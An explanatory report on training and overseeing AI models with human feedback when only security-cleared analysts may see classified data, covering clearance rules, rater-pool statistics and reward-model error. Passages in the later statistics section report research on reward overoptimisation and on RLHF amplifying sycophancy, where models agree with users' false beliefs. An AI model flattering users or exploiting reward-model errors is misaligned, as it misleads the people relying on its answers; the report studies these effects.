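# Human feedback and oversight when only security-cleared staff may see the data

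## How human feedback works, and what classification changes

Human feedback is the use of people's judgements to train, test and check an AI model. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer, so the companies that develop models pay people to read what a model writes and record what they think of it. Nearly any careful reader can do this for most purposes, but when the material contains government secrets, only people with a security clearance and an official reason to see that material may read the model's work on it.

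According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the US Defense Department agreed with eight companies in spring 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on its classified networks. The models already in classified use were standard commercial ones. According to Developments Today's *A Classified Training Environment for AI Models*, they answered questions about secret documents but had not been trained on any. Under a plan reported in *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), the department would train its own copies of commercial models on classified data, remain the sole owner of that data, and only in rare cases let a company employee with the right clearance see it. Most of the people reading the data would then have to come from the government and its cleared contractors.

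### The four jobs

Some people write the answers that a good model should give to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate these answers. This is one kind of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Writing the answers is slow because the writer has to know the subject well enough to produce a good one from scratch.

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two answers to the same request is better. The model writes both answers, and the rater reads and compares them, which is easier than writing a good answer. Raters often also note how much better the preferred answer is, or briefly explain their choice.

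Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model behave badly, to find its weaknesses. A tester might try to coax it into naming an informant, or give it a forged document to see whether it notices. In output review, people or automated classifiers check what the model produces once it is in use. Classifiers are AI systems that sort text into categories such as harmful and benign. A human reviewer of intelligence summaries would look for subtler faults than a classifier usually catches, such as a summary that omits a "probably" from the original report.

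### From labels to a trained model

A few thousand labels cannot cover every request that a model will meet. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. It reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two scores:

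P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the probabilities it gives to the raters' actual choices as high as possible. If raters keep choosing the summary that puts the main finding first, answers written that way will score higher, even though nobody wrote that rule down.

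The reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers to many new requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A second term in the calculation holds the model near its starting point:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

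The constant β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the original model. Without that penalty, models tend to drift towards odd text that reads badly but gets a high score from the reward model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the labels. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model supplies labels in place of a person.

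Training with a reward model extends each rater's judgement to outputs the rater never saw. If the raters in one office all prefer confident prose, the reward model learns to score it higher, and the finished model hedges less in every summary it writes, including summaries of reports that none of those raters has seen. More labels from the same people would not fix this, because they all share the preference.

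### What a clearance opens, and what it does not

The United States sorts classified information into three levels by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage at Confidential, serious damage at Secret, and exceptionally grave damage at Top Secret. A clearance makes a person eligible for material up to one of these levels but does not by itself give access. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists three conditions for access. The person must be eligible, the sponsoring agency must have granted the clearance, and the person must have a validated need to know the specific information.

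Under the need-to-know rule, a clearance alone does not give a person access to information; their work must also require it. The Department of Energy's *HQ-111DE, Comprehensive Security Briefing*, a course for newly cleared staff, says that whoever holds the information must confirm the other person's identity, clearance level and need to know. Rank or office does not override the result of this check.

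Some classified information is further restricted to compartments, each open only to people on its own access list. The main system, Sensitive Compartmented Information, is a designation rather than a fourth level. It gives holders of a Top Secret clearance access to particular compartments and subcompartments, one at a time.

Computer systems are divided in the same way. The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers Secret data. Breaking Defense describes Level 7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to less secure networks, so a developer cannot monitor its model there or send tasks out to its usual raters. Someone with authority has to carry anything that moves in or out.

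### One summary, step by step

Suppose an analyst asks a model for a hundred-word summary of a nine-page Secret report on how a foreign navy fuels its submarines at a certain port. Her office is collecting preference labels to improve its copy of the model, so the model writes two versions and a colleague will choose between them.

The prompt is easy to classify because it contains the report, and a Secret document stays Secret when pasted into a text box. Only people with a Secret clearance and a need to know this report may see the prompt. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which issues the government's directives on classification, forbids agency staff to enter classified information into an AI system that is internet-enabled, connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or interacts with any environment not accredited for such material.

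The two outputs are new documents, so the rules on derivative classification apply to them. Executive Order 13526, the basis of the American system, defines derivative classification as restating or paraphrasing classified information, or otherwise putting it into a new form, and marking the result to match its source. Summarising is a standard example. Each summary is therefore Secret so far as it repeats what made the report Secret, and its permitted readers are the same as the report's. It need not be Secret throughout. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) requires a classification guide to state precisely which elements of information need protection, and at what level. If the guide protects the tonnage of fuel but not the existence of the port, a summary that mentions only the port could be unclassified.

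At the Department of Energy, whoever originates a classified document must ensure that a derivative classifier (a trained person, not an AI system) has classified it properly. If a model wrote the text, the natural candidate for originator is the analyst who asked for it, but the rules date from a time when every document had a human author, and ISOO did not address the point in its notice. An office that produces thousands of paired summaries for labelling would have to either take up a great deal of a classifier's time or treat every pair as Secret. Treating every pair as Secret takes much less work, but it keeps uncleared raters from labelling outputs that they might otherwise have been allowed to see.

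An unclassified prompt can also yield a classified output. Suppose the analyst had pasted in twenty unclassified shipping notices and the model had worked out the fuelling schedule from them. A compilation of unclassified items can be classified if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, classifying such a compilation is a derivative decision if existing guidance already covers it. If the combination reveals something new, the decision must go to an original classification authority, an official who can classify information for the first time. Models are good at joining scattered facts, so this provision may apply more often than its drafters expected.

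A label such as "Second summary better", filed against a random item number, discloses nothing about submarines. The regulations allow classification only where disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause identifiable or describable damage, and it is hard to see what damage that record could do. On a plain reading the label alone is unclassified, though no published rule settles it. But to use the label for training, the office must store it with the prompt and both summaries, and that combined record is Secret. A rater's note that the first summary got the tonnage wrong is also Secret if it gives the right figure. After review, the office might be able to release a total, such as the new model winning 61 percent of its comparisons, but outsiders could not check it.

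The published rules don't settle how to classify the reward model or the final weights. Both are long lists of numbers, computed in part from Secret text. Developments Today described training on classified data as embedding the information in the weights, and Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a contractor's blog post, goes further and asserts that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". That is a vendor's opinion, not law, but it has a reasonable basis. Attackers can sometimes recover training text by querying a model or analysing its weights, and the executive order covers information whatever its physical form. On the other hand, a reward model trained to prefer clear summaries may have retained nothing about any port, and disclosing it would then do no damage that anyone could describe. But nobody can currently inspect a model's weights and certify that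 they hold no secrets. ISOO's notice of March 2026 left existing rules in force and advised agencies to involve their information and classification officers in the decision, but did not mention labels, reward models or weights.

An agency will probably keep everything trained on Secret text on the Secret network and let only cleared people with a need to know use or examine it. The developer then cannot take the improved model off that network to study it, and its own engineers cannot see any of the five items, from prompt to weights, unless they too have the clearance and a need to know.

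The restriction also lasts for years. An official who first classifies information normally sets a term of up to ten years, with a maximum of 25 for most subjects and 75 for material that would reveal a human source. Documents derived from that information keep its declassification date, so a set of labelled summaries made in 2026 from a new report with a ten-year term would stay closed until 2036. The regulations provide a way to contest a classification, and agencies should give a first written response within 60 days. But only authorised holders, meaning people who already have access to the information, may use it, so an academic who suspects that the labels are poor has no standing to ask for them.

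### The size and make-up of the pool

The most recent official total comes from *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. It puts the national security population at about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022, including some 5 million Defense Department personnel and associated contractors. The count includes people eligible for sensitive posts as well as those eligible to see classified information, so it overstates how many people read secrets.

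A more detailed breakdown exists only for an earlier date. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), counted 4,243,937 people eligible for a clearance in October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning they had received the briefing required for access to classified information. There were 1,251,958 people in access at Top Secret: 605,579 government employees and military personnel, 472,576 contractors, and 173,803 people the records did not place in either group. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists this as the latest such report available to the public.

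Since then, the number of people eligible for access to classified information seems to have grown faster than the number who actually have it. ClearanceJobs, reading a Defense Department chart for early fiscal 2026, put the first number at roughly 5.5 million and the second at only 2.2 to 2.4 million. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which has a later version of the chart, attributes growth in both groups to hiring in the armed forces and federal law enforcement. It also notes that the data include people who have left but remain eligible. The chart omits four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, where much compartmented work is done.

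Adding people takes months. For the tier that includes Top Secret, the fastest 90 percent of cases took 148 days end to end in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, down from 205 the quarter before, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The target is 75 days. ClearanceJobs reported a longer average, across all cases, of 243 days for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance, with more than half of that time spent on the final decision after the investigators had finished. These figures deserve some caution because GAO found 86 percent of the fiscal 2024 timeliness data it analysed to be inaccurate, mostly in a way that made the process look faster than it was, though officials have since changed the method of calculation. Many new staff start work on a preliminary decision, but this does not necessarily give them access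 to compartmented information.

Little is published about who these people are. Citizenship is the clearest point, because Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for US citizens, apart from a narrow provision for limited access by foreign nationals with special skills. ODNI's public count separated government staff from contractors but did not break the total down by occupation, age, sex or ethnicity, so it cannot be used to tell how many are analysts rather than mechanics or network administrators. ODNI's *Annual Demographic Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) covers minorities, women and people with disabilities in the intelligence agencies, which employ a small part of the cleared population. The armed forces supply a much larger part, and fewer than one in five active-duty members are women. The whole pool therefore probably leans male, though this is weak evidence about the analysts in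 any one office.

For a given labelling task, the national totals hardly matter. If the submarine report were instead Top Secret and in a compartment, 200 people might be on its access list. This number and the next three are invented, because the government does not publish the size of compartments. Many of the 200 would be commanders, security officers and technicians who keep the systems running, which might leave 60 analysts. Perhaps 15 of them would know enough about naval logistics to notice a wrong inference. Without those who wrote the report and those whose superiors will not release them for labelling, five would remain. The 1.25 million others with Top Secret access could not label the report, because their work gives them no reason to read it.

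This scarcity is partly a choice. Need to know depends on a person's duties, so an agency could add people to the list by making labelling an official duty. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving an already vetted worker within the Defense Department takes up to two days, so clearance would not be the obstacle. But each person added could leak the data, and compartments exist to limit how many people could do so.

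Ordinary labelling is done on a much larger scale. For Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, Touvron and colleagues reported collecting 1,418,091 human comparisons and 27,540 example answers. Published totals have since become scarce; Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave each subject's share of the comparisons but not the total. If the five raters each worked two hours a week and judged ten pairs an hour, a fast pace when there is a nine-page report to read, they would produce about 5,000 labels a year. They would need a little over 280 years to match Llama 2's total.

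A commercial model arrives on the classified network with its general manners already trained from other people's labels, so the cleared staff would only need to teach it one office's kind of summary, which is a much smaller job. Unclassified projects can also use small pools of raters. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors. But OpenAI hired them on the open market after a screening test and could have recruited more or replaced any who did poorly, while the head of the submarine office has only the five people on the access list.

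## What statistics predicts for a small pool of raters

An office with five qualified raters might collect 5,000 preference labels a year. The pool is small, and its members probably think alike. In statistical theory, these are separate problems. Adding raters of the same sort reduces the error that comes from having few raters, but not any error that all the raters share.

### From preferences to scores

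Section 1's formula for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives first, every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward score, gives the version in section 1. Turned round, it converts votes into scores:

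r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer A to B. Suppose they prefer summary A to summary B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. The score gap between A and B is ln 3, or 1.10, and the gap between B and C is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If C scores 0, B scores 0.41 and A scores about 1.5. The model then predicts that raters would prefer A to C 82 percent of the time, although nobody has compared them. If raters later prefer A to C in only 70 of 100 comparisons, no scores fit all three results exactly, and training finds the scores that make the votes as a whole most likely.

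If a rater is harsh about everything, her harshness cancels out when she compares two summaries. But a preference for confident wording can affect her choice if one summary is confident and the other hedged.

### Four parts of a rating

Let y be a rater's judgement, in reward points, of how much better the confident summary in a pair is than the hedged one. It has four parts:

y = q + c + b + e

The true difference in quality is q. The shared bias, c, is an error that all raters in the pool tend to make in the same direction. Each rater's own bias, b, varies from person to person around zero, with variance σ_b². The noise, e, varies from label to label, with variance σ_e², and includes errors from lapses of attention.

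Suppose K raters give n labels in total, n/K each, and the office averages them. Each rater's own bias appears in n/K of the n labels, so it has a weight of 1/K in the average and contributes σ_b²/K² to the variance. There are K raters, which makes σ_b²/K. The same reasoning for the n separate noise terms gives σ_e²/n. If the raters' biases and the noise are independent:

variance of the average = σ_b²/K + σ_e²/n

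The shared bias is missing from this formula because it is the same in every label. It moves the average by c, whatever K and n are. The typical (root-mean-square) error includes it:

typical error = √(c² + σ_b²/K + σ_e²/n)

Suppose the raters' own biases have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 1. If 10,000 labels are split evenly among five raters, the variance of the average label is 0.04/5 + 1/10,000 = 0.0081. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.09. With 500 raters, it is about 0.013.

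| Raters | Labels | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, shared bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.089 | 0.134 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.101 |

On these figures, once five raters have produced a thousand or so labels, collecting more would barely improve the estimate, even if they matched Llama 2's total. Going from five raters to 500 cuts the error nearly sevenfold with no shared bias, but only by a quarter with a shared bias of 0.1. With that bias, the larger pool would also look more trustworthy than it was. Its margin of error (two standard errors) would be 0.027 with or without the bias, so the range around its biased estimate would usually exclude the true value. The five raters' margin would be 0.18, wide enough that their range would usually include it.

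Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about commercial raters, who often work in teams under the same conditions. They use the design effect, a correction from survey statistics equal to 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m people whose answers have a correlation of ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If each group is instead one rater's labels, the same formula makes the five raters' 10,000 labels about as informative as one label each from 130 people. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label for AI training.

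Biased labels can be worse than none. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies a related problem, using extra labels to estimate how a new decision rule would perform. As biased labels accumulate, the paper's measure of error approaches a fixed level proportional to the square of the bias. Under some conditions, if that level is higher than the error without any labels, it is best to collect none. An office that collects its own labels already has a commercial model trained on other people's labels, so its own labels have to improve on that model.

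### Agreement between raters

To check its labels, an office would probably start with inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same label to the same item, corrected for chance. For two raters the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

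The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive-bias triggers in news articles, two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 articles about whether a bandwagon effect was present. But one found it in only three articles and the other in four, and at those rates they would agree 87 percent of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.23. For negativity bias, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11. *BAIT* attributes this gap to a difference in threshold, which is the rater's own bias, b, in the equation above.

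Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with graded scales, incomplete data and any number of raters, so it would suit an office where not every analyst sees every pair.

Neither percent agreement nor kappa takes the right answer into account. Suppose two analysts almost always choose the more confident summary, and that summary is the worse one in 30 of 100 pairs. If they agree on 96 pairs and each picks the first summary about half the time, their kappa is 0.92, but each is wrong about 30 times. Two people from different backgrounds who each make 15 mistakes in 100, independently of one another, would agree on only about 75 pairs and have a kappa of 0.49, even though each is right about 85 times, compared with about 70 for each analyst.

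*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated image labelling. The agreement score rose when raters followed the same convention and fell when two sizeable groups followed different ones, even if the total number of raters was higher. An office that added an outsider to a uniform pool might therefore see its agreement score fall while its labels improved.

The usual remedy is to compare the raters with a second group. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, a separate, more expert team labelled 210 of the items, and the regular raters agreed with that team 91 percent of the time on average. A compartment with five qualified analysts can form a second team only by taking people from the first.

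### What optimisation does to an error

Training against a reward model can favour answers that the model mistakenly scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and then fell.

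One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. There the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − γd)

The penalty term in section 1 measures the model's distance from the starting model, and d is the square root of that distance. The constants α and γ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2γ), and the gain falls to zero at twice that value of d.

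Some of this comes from selecting answers by a noisy score. If a score is true quality plus independent noise with a quarter of true quality's variance, and both are normally distributed, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 2.4 points better. This effect slows the gain but can't reverse it, so Gao and colleagues inferred that the fall must come from other kinds of error, or from noise that isn't independent and normally distributed. More data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Five raters would need about five months to produce that many, although an office that began with a trained commercial reward model might need fewer comparisons.

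*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train the language model directly on preferences, so an office cannot avoid the problem by going without a reward model.

A newer result is more favorable to small datasets. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best attainable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. By that formula alone, going from 5,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million would raise the ceiling by only about 29 percent, though this is just a rough guide because the constants depend on the task. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But the labels came from a model, and the noise affected each one independently.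 Aouad and colleagues did not test a bias common to all the labels.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied that kind of bias in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Their proof shows how raters' preference for agreeable answers passes into the reward scores even with unlimited data, when there is no sampling error. They then had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user held a false belief. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from more candidates made the model agree with the user more often on those questions and correct the user more often on the rest, so optimisation also strengthens the preferences that raters get right.

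The size of the effect depends on the penalty strength, β. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an error of Δ in the score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the favoured one by e^(Δ/β) at the theoretical optimum. With the shared bias of 0.1 from the table, raters comparing two equally good summaries would prefer the confident one 52.5 percent of the time, which few people would notice. If β is also 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either summary, the trained model will write the confident one 73 percent of the time when choosing between the two. A heavier penalty would reduce this, but it would also hold back the improvements the office wanted.

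Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since a rater who shares the prompt's mistaken premise will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. In a small office with five people on the access list, the analysts who ask the questions will often also judge the answers, or will at least have read the same reports as those who do.

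### Dividing a fixed number of labels

An office with five raters and time for 5,000 labels could label 5,000 pairs once each, or have all five raters label the same 1,000 pairs. According to recent research, the better choice depends on whether the labels are for testing a model or training one.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, using data on topics such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. In every dataset, about 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to reliably tell a better model from a worse one on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. The choice of measure mattered a good deal. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items help when the aim is to match the majority's verdict, and more raters help when the aim is to capture the range of opinion.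 Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. A pool of five analysts can't supply ten opinions per item, which matters less for checking a figure in a summary than for judging whether the summary's tone is suitable.

Those simulations treated the labels on each item as if they came from new people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for the same raters labeling many items. For one dataset, the number of labels needed to compare two models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They also cut a dataset with 123 raters down to five and repeated the analysis, which is close to the submarine office's situation. However, they treated the five as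 the whole dataset, so they could test whether a result would recur with the same people, but not whether anyone else would agree with it.

For training, the evidence favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concluded that when examples are cheap and raters are good enough, it is better to label many examples once than a few repeatedly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated predicting a panel of raters' votes under 15 budgets, and spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15. In each of three collections of emotion labels, a second label on the same item improved the predictions less than half as much as the first.

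An office limited to five raters gains little from having all of them label every pair, because the rater term in the variance is σ_b²/5 either way. It still needs some overlap to measure how much its raters differ. With 5,000 labels, one reasonable split would be to have all five raters label the same 200 pairs and have one rater label each of 4,000 other pairs.

### When a few experts do better

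Some questions have a right answer that only a specialist is likely to know. An analyst who understands naval logistics can see that a summary misstates a fuelling schedule, while someone without that knowledge can do little better than guess. On such questions, one specialist's judgment may be more useful than many guesses.

Suppose each expert is right 90 percent of the time on a choice between two options, lay raters are right less often, everyone errs independently, and the majority decides. Five experts would then reach the right answer 99.1 percent of the time. The table gives the smallest odd number of lay raters needed to match that accuracy; the number in the third row is rounded.

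| Accuracy of each lay rater | To match one expert | To match five experts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 9 | 33 |
| 60 percent | 41 | 139 |
| 55 percent | about 165 | about 570 |
| 50 percent or less | impossible | impossible |

The numbers climb steeply because votes from weak raters carry little information. A bound in *Minority Reports* (2025) implies that each added rater multiplies the majority's error by roughly √(4φ(1 − φ)), where φ is the chance that a single rater is wrong. This factor is 0.6 for the experts, so each added expert removes about 40 percent of the remaining error. It is 0.98 for lay raters who are right 60 percent of the time. When raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the result worse. A majority of 101 raters who are each right 45 percent of the time would be right only about 16 percent of the time.

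Lay raters can share errors too. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared labels for names in news articles. It cites expert error rates usually under 10 percent, while a majority vote of crowd workers was wrong 36.6 percent of the time. Accepting the right label whenever any worker had given it still left 15.3 percent wrong, and no method of counting the votes could have corrected those errors.

The experts' advantage depends heavily on their making different mistakes. If all five analysts have the same training and go wrong on the same 10 percent of items, their five votes are no more accurate than one, and the number of lay raters at 60 percent accuracy needed to match them falls from 139 to 41. In the earlier example, five experts with no shared bias had a typical error of 0.09, so 500 lay raters giving the same number of labels would do better only if their own shared bias was below about 0.089.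 If the experts' shared bias is 0.1, the lay raters do better as long as theirs is below 0.134.

### What an office would have to measure

To replace these invented figures with real ones, an office would first need to measure how much its raters' biases differ and how noisy their labels are. To do that, it would need to record who gave each label, have every rater label some of the same pairs, and have raters label some pairs twice without knowing it.

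Repeat labels would also test the assumption that noise averages out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in a particular direction, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. A pool of five is hardly large enough to remove anyone from, and it is also too small to give a good estimate of how much raters' biases vary. If five raters' biases have an estimated standard deviation of 0.2, and biases are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.12 to 0.57.

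The office would also need to know how accurate its raters are on questions with a known answer, what share of its work is made up of such questions, how often its raters make the same mistakes, and how far training moves the model from its starting point. It could collect all of this inside the compartment if someone can establish the right answers without relying on the five raters.

Shared bias is harder to detect, because comparing the five raters with one another won't reveal it. Cleared and uncleared people could label the same unclassified pairs. The difference between their averages would estimate how far apart the two groups are, but it wouldn't show which is closer to the truth. With the figures used here, five cleared raters would be too few even to estimate that gap, since a difference of 0.1 is barely larger than their standard error of 0.09. Reducing the standard error to 0.05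 would take at least 16 cleared raters, even with an unlimited number of uncleared ones. The cleared raters could come from several offices, because the pairs would be unclassified, but the result would then describe cleared analysts in general and might not hold for the five on this access list.

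## Experiments on raters' backgrounds, expertise and judgement

No published experiment has had cleared and uncleared people label the same pairs of model outputs. Computer scientists have compared how ordinary raters of different ages, sexes and politics judge the same text, and a few have trained models on each group's ratings. Political scientists and psychologists have tested people who work in national security, or soon will, but on tasks other than labelling.

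A rater choosing between two summaries judges both facts, such as a tonnage of fuel, and values, such as whether the tone suits the reader. Two raters can disagree about values without either being wrong. The experiments on raters' backgrounds are mostly about values.

### Learning the task or learning the writer

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines models trained on three collections of text written by small groups of paid crowd workers. OpenBookQA has 5,457 science questions from 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24 percent of them. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions from 132 workers. MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, has 402,517 examples from 380 workers.

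They first gave BERT, a model that is small by current standards, the identity of each example's writer. Its accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. The answer to a science question doesn't depend on who wrote the question, so the model must have been using the workers' habits. For instance, one worker might tend to make the right option the longest. When trained to predict the writer from the text alone, the model also identified CommonsenseQA's five most prolific workers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means no missed or false identifications.

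Geva and colleagues then trained the model on some workers' questions and tested it on other workers' questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower in all five of these tests than on a random split of the same size. The test sets had only about 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are rough. On the other two collections, accuracy fell in about half the tests, by up to 10 points. To check whether some workers just wrote harder questions, the researchers moved 10 to 30% of a prolific worker's questions into the training set. In the two smaller collections, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if the questions were just hard.

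MNLI showed little of this effect. Geva and colleagues suggest that this is because it is larger and its work was spread more evenly. A classified office would look more like OpenBookQA, because five analysts who wrote equal numbers of example answers would each supply 20 percent. The finding applies less well to preference labels, since a rater reveals much less of her own style by picking one of two texts than by writing one. For written data, Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on examples written by people who contributed nothing to its training. In the submarine office, that would mean keeping one or two of the five analysts out of the training work.

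### Raters from different groups

Researchers later began publishing datasets that included information about the raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo et al., 2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, along with each rater's demographic details. Many people rated each conversation, and the dataset keeps the spread of their ratings instead of a single combined rating.

Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people to talk with language models about subjects on which people's values differ. The participants came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data for personalised fine-tuning. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The dataset includes samples of 300 people each from Britain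 and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. A pool of cleared American staff, almost all of them US citizens, could not come close to the dataset's range of backgrounds. But an office that labels summaries of shipping reports will meet few of the divisive subjects that Kirk and colleagues chose.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers on toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training so that raters would see some bad ones. People who rated the same answer disagreed roughly 85 percent of the time.

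Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 percent more than white participants. These figures come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe odds rather than scale points. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. On the measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. Copies trained on white participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and copies trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

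The cleared population probably leans male, so these results suggest at most that a model trained on its labels might tolerate slightly more toxic language. Members of the same group often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group, so five men on an access list could easily rate differently from the average man in the study. Toxicity is also rare in summaries of fuelling reports.

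How ratings were collected and combined had larger effects than the raters' backgrounds. Training on every rating cut toxicity by about 53 percent more than training on the majority vote, and a five-point scale did about 22 percent better than a yes-or-no question. An office could adopt both practices regardless of who its raters were.

Natural groups of raters differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference between two models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a known amount of bias. It takes preference pairs about hiring and alters their labels by a dose, q, which ranges from 0 (labels unchanged) to 1 (every label favours the stereotypical recommendation). Reward models fine-tuned on 400 of these pairs then select the 2,000 answers used to train a language model. An agency could use the same design with unclassified summaries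 to measure how strong a shared preference for confident wording must be before it noticeably changes the finished model.

OpinionGPT's developers deliberately narrowed the pool of writers to make each group's biases visible. The model, one of the systems tested in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), has eleven variants, each fine-tuned only on text from one group, such as Germans, conservatives or old people. A cleared office that fine-tunes a model on its own analysts' writing follows much the same procedure, though for a different reason.

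### How sure the professionals are

A rater's politics should have little effect on whether she spots a wrong tonnage, but expertise should help a great deal, as it did in the name-labelling comparison in section 2. However, people who know a subject well can still misjudge how reliable their knowledge is.

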